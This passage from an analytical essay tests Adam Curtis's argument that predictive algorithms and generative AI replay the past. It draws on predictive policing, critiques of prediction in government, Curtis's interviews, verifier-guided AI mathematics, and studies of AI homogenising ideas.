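Curtis's claims conflict less than they seem to. If predictive algorithms are bad at foreseeing anything new, it makes sense that governments relying on them are taken by surprise. Talking Politics lists the question of whether Big Data's powers have been oversold directly under the shocks that nobody saw coming. The real conflict is over influence, because Curtis can't easily say both that these systems make everyone repeat themselves and that they mostly show people what they would have chosen anyway.

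Curtis's doubts about prediction are best reconciled with his argument that it keeps society in its past by looking at officials rather than the public. A system that predicts badly and influences no voters can still keep policy from changing if the people making policy trust it. Curtis comes close to saying this in Prospect, where he describes British administrators in India as a few frightened people in isolated outposts who collected data partly to hide from their own fear. On this view, even inaccurate records can keep a government doing what it already does, as long as they reassure its officials.

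There is some evidence that people go on trusting systems like this. After the eBay results were widely reported, Justin Rao, an economist at Microsoft, looked at how other companies responded on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their marketing departments now had reason to think they might be wasting millions, but most carried on, and advertising on companies' own names fell by only 10 per cent.

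The reconciliation is weak here, though, because marketing departments aren't governments. To show that trust in prediction keeps policy from changing, Curtis would need cases in which officials had another option and dropped it because of a forecast, and he gives none. Officials may also cite data to justify a decision they had already made, in which case policy would stay the same even without the computer. And governments that rely on data sometimes change course very suddenly, as they did in 2008 and 2020.

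### How a wrong prediction can confirm itself

Predictive policing gives Curtis a stronger case than any he used. Police decide where to patrol using a program that predicts crime from past records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing. A force has ten patrols, and each records five offences a month wherever it goes. Last month the force happened to send six patrols to the north and four to the south, so it recorded 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. The program estimates that the north has 60 per cent of the crime, so the force sends six patrols there again. They record another 30 offences, which makes the prediction appear completely accurate.

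If the program instead sends eight patrols to whichever district has the longer record, the record becomes more skewed towards the north, even though the drug dealers haven't changed their behaviour. The next month adds 40 offences to the north's record and 10 to the south's, so the north has 70 of the 100 offences on file. A month later it has 110 out of 150, or 73 per cent.

So the loop doesn't need the kind of influence that the eBay experiment casts doubt on. The prediction changes where the police look, and the program then learns from what they record there. For *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a commercial policing program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The program would have sent officers mostly to poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The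 loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, because victims report them whether or not a patrol is nearby. A police force can also break the loop by sending some patrols out at random and comparing the results.

Officials repeat this patrol policy because they trust a bad prediction, so the example fits both Curtis's argument that algorithms keep society in its past and his doubts that prediction works. But patrol allocation is a small policy, and its repetition falls far short of showing that a whole society can't imagine its future.

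### Error, injustice and missing alternatives

Most critics of prediction in government have different worries from Curtis's. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, examines the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. The four reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems and tested seven objections against each. For example, the data may measure the wrong thing, since an arrest is not the same as a crime. The people being assessed may differ from those in the training data. Some outcomes in life can't be predicted well by any method, and people harmed by a wrong prediction often have no good way to contest it. The paper concludes that the objections apply to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them. It argues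 that developers should have to show that a system does no harm.

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British Ministry of Justice project to identify people likely to commit murder, which officials had originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. Statewatch objected that the data came from institutions with a record of bias. It also said the data covered people with no criminal conviction and included sensitive details such as histories of self-harm. The ministry replied that the project was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction.

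The ministry could answer some of those objections with better data and a proper appeals process, but Curtis's complaint would apply just as much to an accurate and fair system. He would presumably ask why the state tries to predict who will kill instead of asking what kind of country would have fewer killings. That is a reasonable question, but a government can do both, and for someone wrongly marked as a future murderer, the error is a more urgent problem than the lack of a political vision.

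The two criticisms are most alike in one of Wang and her colleagues' seven objections, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that knows a defendant will probably miss a hearing can lock the defendant up, send a text message the day before or pay the bus fare. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so somebody still has to choose between them by deciding what the court is meant to achieve.

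## Generative AI as a replay of the past, 2024 and 2025

By 2024 Curtis was applying his argument to generative AI. These models learn patterns from large stores of text, images or sound and use them to produce new material. The language models behind chatbots are predictive algorithms. Given the words "the minister resigned after the", a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. Unlike Spotify's system, which could only choose among existing songs, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so Curtis had to argue that even the new material these models produce is really old.

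### The haunted house

In early 2024 Curtis talked to the musician Natalie Mering, who records as Weyes Blood and for whom he had made concert visuals. In their conversation, published by Autre as *God Turn Me Into a Flower*, he told her his theory that "AI has nothing to do with the future". He said that people give machines masses of past culture and the machines "regurgitate it to us in new forms", so everyone is living in a haunted house.

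Mering had just asked Curtis about hauntology. The philosopher Jacques Derrida coined the word in the 1990s as a pun on "ontology", the study of what exists. He used it to describe how something absent can still affect the present, as communism did after the Soviet Union fell. Mark Fisher, the theorist who challenged Curtis in Berlin in 2015, applied it to music and television. Mering summarised Fisher's idea as being haunted by "the future that we never had". Curtis agreed, and said he and Fisher used to meet and talk about it. He had told Brooks in 2021 that Fisher first got in touch when he began writing about how culture haunts people.

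But Fisher's ghost is a future that people once expected and still miss, which might give them a reason to demand it. Curtis means the past itself, and he describes nostalgia to Mering as "a terrible ghost" that calls people back to live with it. AI models learn from old text that includes utopian novels, abandoned plans and failed manifestos. If Fisher is right that lost futures survive in the culture, a model could replay those too.

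Curtis gave a fuller version of this argument to the author Nathalie Olah in Crack Magazine's *The Map No Longer Matches the Terrain* in September 2024. He called AI "a strange haunting" and a vast collage of the dreams and fantasies people have put online. He said it can't have imagination because it has to learn from things that have already happened, while good progressive politics "imagines something that doesn't yet exist". He also said that AI treats the world as a static system, and repeated his 2011 complaint that engineers think the world will stabilise if they get the feedback right.

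Curtis made some concessions to Olah as well. He expected AI to be "a very good administrative system", and had heard that software was clearing appointment backlogs in the National Health Service. He admitted that people sometimes appreciate Spotify's recommendations. He described a possible future in which a benign AI manages many people's lives. Everyone would feel like an individual, but the machine would treat them as very much alike and give them all more Taylor Swift. Curtis wasn't sure how far he believed in this future, and he objected to it by asking "who writes the code?"

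That question doesn't depend on AI being stuck in the past. In 2021 Curtis said that rulers who rely on data get taken by surprise. But if AI administers well, his worry has to be that good administration will replace politics, or that whoever controls the administration will have too much power.

### *Shifty* and Curtis's own replays

Curtis's five-part series *Shifty* came out on BBC iPlayer on 14 June 2025. It follows Britain from Margaret Thatcher's government to the Millennium Dome, using archive footage and captions without his usual narration. The series ends long before generative AI, but interviewers asked him about AI.

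Curtis made his main remarks on AI in *Shifty*, an interview for the art magazine Frieze (Burns, 2025). He said that "absolutely no one knows what it's going to be" and that people project their fears and fantasies onto it. He argued that AI is never neutral, because whoever writes the first line of code is "the ideologist". He also said that AI is "obsessed with the past", much as the public is still obsessed with the Beatles.

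These two claims are in tension. If an ideologist shapes the system, its output reflects that person's aims for society as well as the past. Developers shape it less through code than through later training, when they choose which answers to reward and which to discourage. A company could train a model to produce arguments for change, such as land reform, from old books. The remark about the ideologist is the better one, and it weakens the claim that AI can only replay the past.

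In the summer of 2025, Curtis and the film director Ari Aster discussed nostalgia and trauma in *‘Nobody believes in the future any more’* (2025). Curtis said that people increasingly search their own memories for the reason they feel bad, "rather like AI goes back and reworks the past". AI is only a comparison here, since people can go over their memories without it. He added that those in power only want to manage people, and that managers never tell stories but keep people in place by repeating things.

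Curtis gave technology a more active role in *Adam Curtis Interview on 'Shifty'* (2025), a transcript that a blogger posted in August. He described a loop he calls "distraction extraction", in which online systems keep people slightly anxious, the anxiety keeps them online, and companies extract their data and their anger. In 2021 he had called fears of social media manipulation overblown, so he had evidently returned to his second claim, that these systems shape what people do.

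Curtis also admits that he replays the past. He told Mering that he is "one of the worst offenders" because he repurposes old footage. UnHerd reports that he uses captions in *Shifty* to ask whether the series is "just another feedback loop of nostalgia". In *Block to the Future*, Reynolds (2025) quotes Curtis as calling the constant loop of nostalgia a block to the future and adding, "And it is also the way this series is made. My bad." A critic in the Morning Star complained that the series was a "simple collage of images", which is close to how Curtis describes AI.

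In the interview that the blogger transcribed, Curtis defends his films by saying that he reworks the past to make people look at the present differently. This is a good defence, but it creates a problem for his argument about AI. If old footage in a new order can show people something new, then learning only from the past doesn't stop a system from producing something new. A lot depends on how someone chooses among the possible arrangements. Curtis told Mering that he edits by what he genuinely reacts to. He told Max Jeffery, in The Spectator's *‘modern power makes me cry’* (2025), that the introduction to his film *Bitter Lake* took about nine months to think of and ten minutes to make.

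Curtis's best-known evidence of stagnation that summer was that studios were making four films about the Beatles, a band that formed 65 years earlier. He told Ewens (2025), in *Documentarian Adam Curtis*, that "no one actually comes up with anything new", and compared the films to people in the 1960s listening to a musical from Queen Victoria's time. A commenter on Reynolds's blog replied that lots of people in the 1960s did, since Gilbert and Sullivan were still popular. Another pointed to the decade's wider Victorian revival and mentioned "Mr Kite", a Beatles song whose words John Lennon took largely from a Victorian circus poster. A period can replay old culture while making new culture, so the four films don't show that nobody is making anything new.

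### How a model can find something new

Curtis's third claim is that these systems cannot conceive of what has not happened. A language model's guesses do come from past text, but developers can have it make many attempts, test each one with a checker that recognises a correct answer, and keep those that pass.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, and at each step the model guesses correctly once in a thousand tries. Its chance of guessing the whole proof without any checks is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If a checker confirms each correct step before the model goes on, the model needs about a thousand tries per step, or ten thousand in all. Real proofs are harder because a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the model has to try many routes and abandon the ones that fail.

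Developers can also train the model on the attempts that passed, so it learns from results that no person produced. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without records of human games. It played against itself, with the rules determining who won, and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Curtis's first claim, that the systems learn only from records of what people have done, is false of a program like this.

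A much bigger result came in November 2026 with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released the proof on 20 November, and that it was found with the company's model, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

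Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have copied one from old text. Curtis's third claim, taken literally, is therefore wrong. A defender could reply that Bernhard Riemann had set the goal in 1859 and that mathematicians already agreed on what would count as reaching it. This is a better reply than saying that the proof was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics, which is true of every human proof too. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

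Models do worse on work without such a checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also judged their own attempts poorly, preferring them to better work by people.

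This is much closer to what Curtis describes. The comparison with mathematics is loose, though, because the two kinds of work differ in more than whether a program can check the answer. Epoch's tasks also come from one organisation, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The results suggest that current models have weak research judgement, but do not show that models can never have a new idea.

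### Whether politics has a checker

Some government work offers a rough way to check a program's answers. For example, a hospital can measure how long patients wait, so software can try thousands of timetables and keep the one with the shortest waits. This fits Curtis's concession that AI will be good at administration.

Someone still has to decide what to measure. In *Adam Curtis Interview on 'Shifty'*, the interviewer recalls a studio audience berating Tony Blair because a target for quick doctors' appointments had made it hard to book one for later. Curtis replies that people in power can easily game targets, and that "what the target culture cannot deal with is power". He compares targets to the Soviet plan of the late 1980s, which he says became even more absurd when officials brought in computers to make it rational. A system that searches more thoroughly for ways to meet a bad target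 could make this problem worse.

It is much harder to see what could check a political goal. Suppose a party asks a model for a hundred programmes for the country, and some are unlike anything a party has proposed before. An opinion poll could rank them, but only by what people want before anyone has argued for the programmes. Simulated voters would be quicker, but developers would have to build them from old surveys. Curtis's objection is strong here, because even if the model offered something new, the checker would reject it as unfamiliar.

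An election is better than a poll because it tests a programme on real people after a public argument. But a country can't run a thousand elections and keep the best result, and a majority can vote for something terrible. A vote establishes only that enough people supported a programme, so it can't validate the programme the way Lean can validate a proof.

This leaves Curtis with a narrower version of his third claim. A machine may be able to describe a society that has never existed, but no program can settle whether people ought to build it, and politicians can't settle it with certainty either. Without a way to check the answer, there is good reason to leave the decision to the people who have to live with the result, but they won't necessarily have better ideas than a machine.

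Curtis's favourite recent example of political imagination also shows how much people depend on the past. Drawing on the historian Christopher Clark, he said in the same interview that "left", "right" and "ideology" came out of the revolutions of 1848, before which people had no language for what was happening to them. But all three terms date from the French Revolution, half a century earlier. People in the 1840s made a new politics partly by giving old words new uses. Curtis says this kind of recombination cannot produce a future when a machine does it.

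He also said the new language caught on because factories put huge numbers of exploited workers in the same place, and the workers realised that together they had power. A model might have come up with the right words, but it could not have brought those workers together.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

Curtis's second claim, that the systems' output shapes later behaviour, is easier to test. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, describes a loop very like Curtis's. Models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become surer of them, and what those users write helps train the next model. Qiu and colleagues worried that this would reduce the variety of beliefs and might entrench false ones.

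Suppose everyone in a group is 60 per cent sure of something false, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model that learns from them also gives 60 per cent. If they mistake its answer for independent evidence, they multiply their odds by 1.5, which gives 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. Each time developers retrain the model on the group's new beliefs and everyone repeats the mistake, their confidence rises again, first to 84 per cent and then to 96, although nobody has learned anything new. If they had recognised that the model was repeating their own views, they would have stayed at 60.

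Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the loop and ran simulations in which language models played the users. They also analysed a public collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT models. They measured the variety of ideas in these conversations and found that it dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT were released, and that the drops lasted.

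This is consistent with the loop but far from proof of it. A new version may attract different users or lead people to use the chatbot for different tasks, and either could reduce variety without changing anyone's beliefs. The conversations also don't show whether people carried the narrower ideas into the rest of their lives, or whether later models learned from them.

Experiments give better evidence that AI affects what people produce. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five experiments from an earlier study, which had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. They measured how much the ideas within each group resembled one another. In 37 of 45 comparisons, people who used ChatGPT produced a less varied set of ideas. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people who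 used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In the podcast experiment on Spotify, personalised recommendations made people's listening less alike, whereas AI assistance seems to make a group's ideas more alike. This may be because Spotify starts from each listener's own history, while people who ask ChatGPT the same question get similar answers. However, the brainstorming tasks were short and artificial, and the experiments did not test whether people still had similar ideas once they stopped using ChatGPT. Similar ideas also do not necessarily repeat the past. Nine people had the same idea for a toy, but that idea may well have been new.
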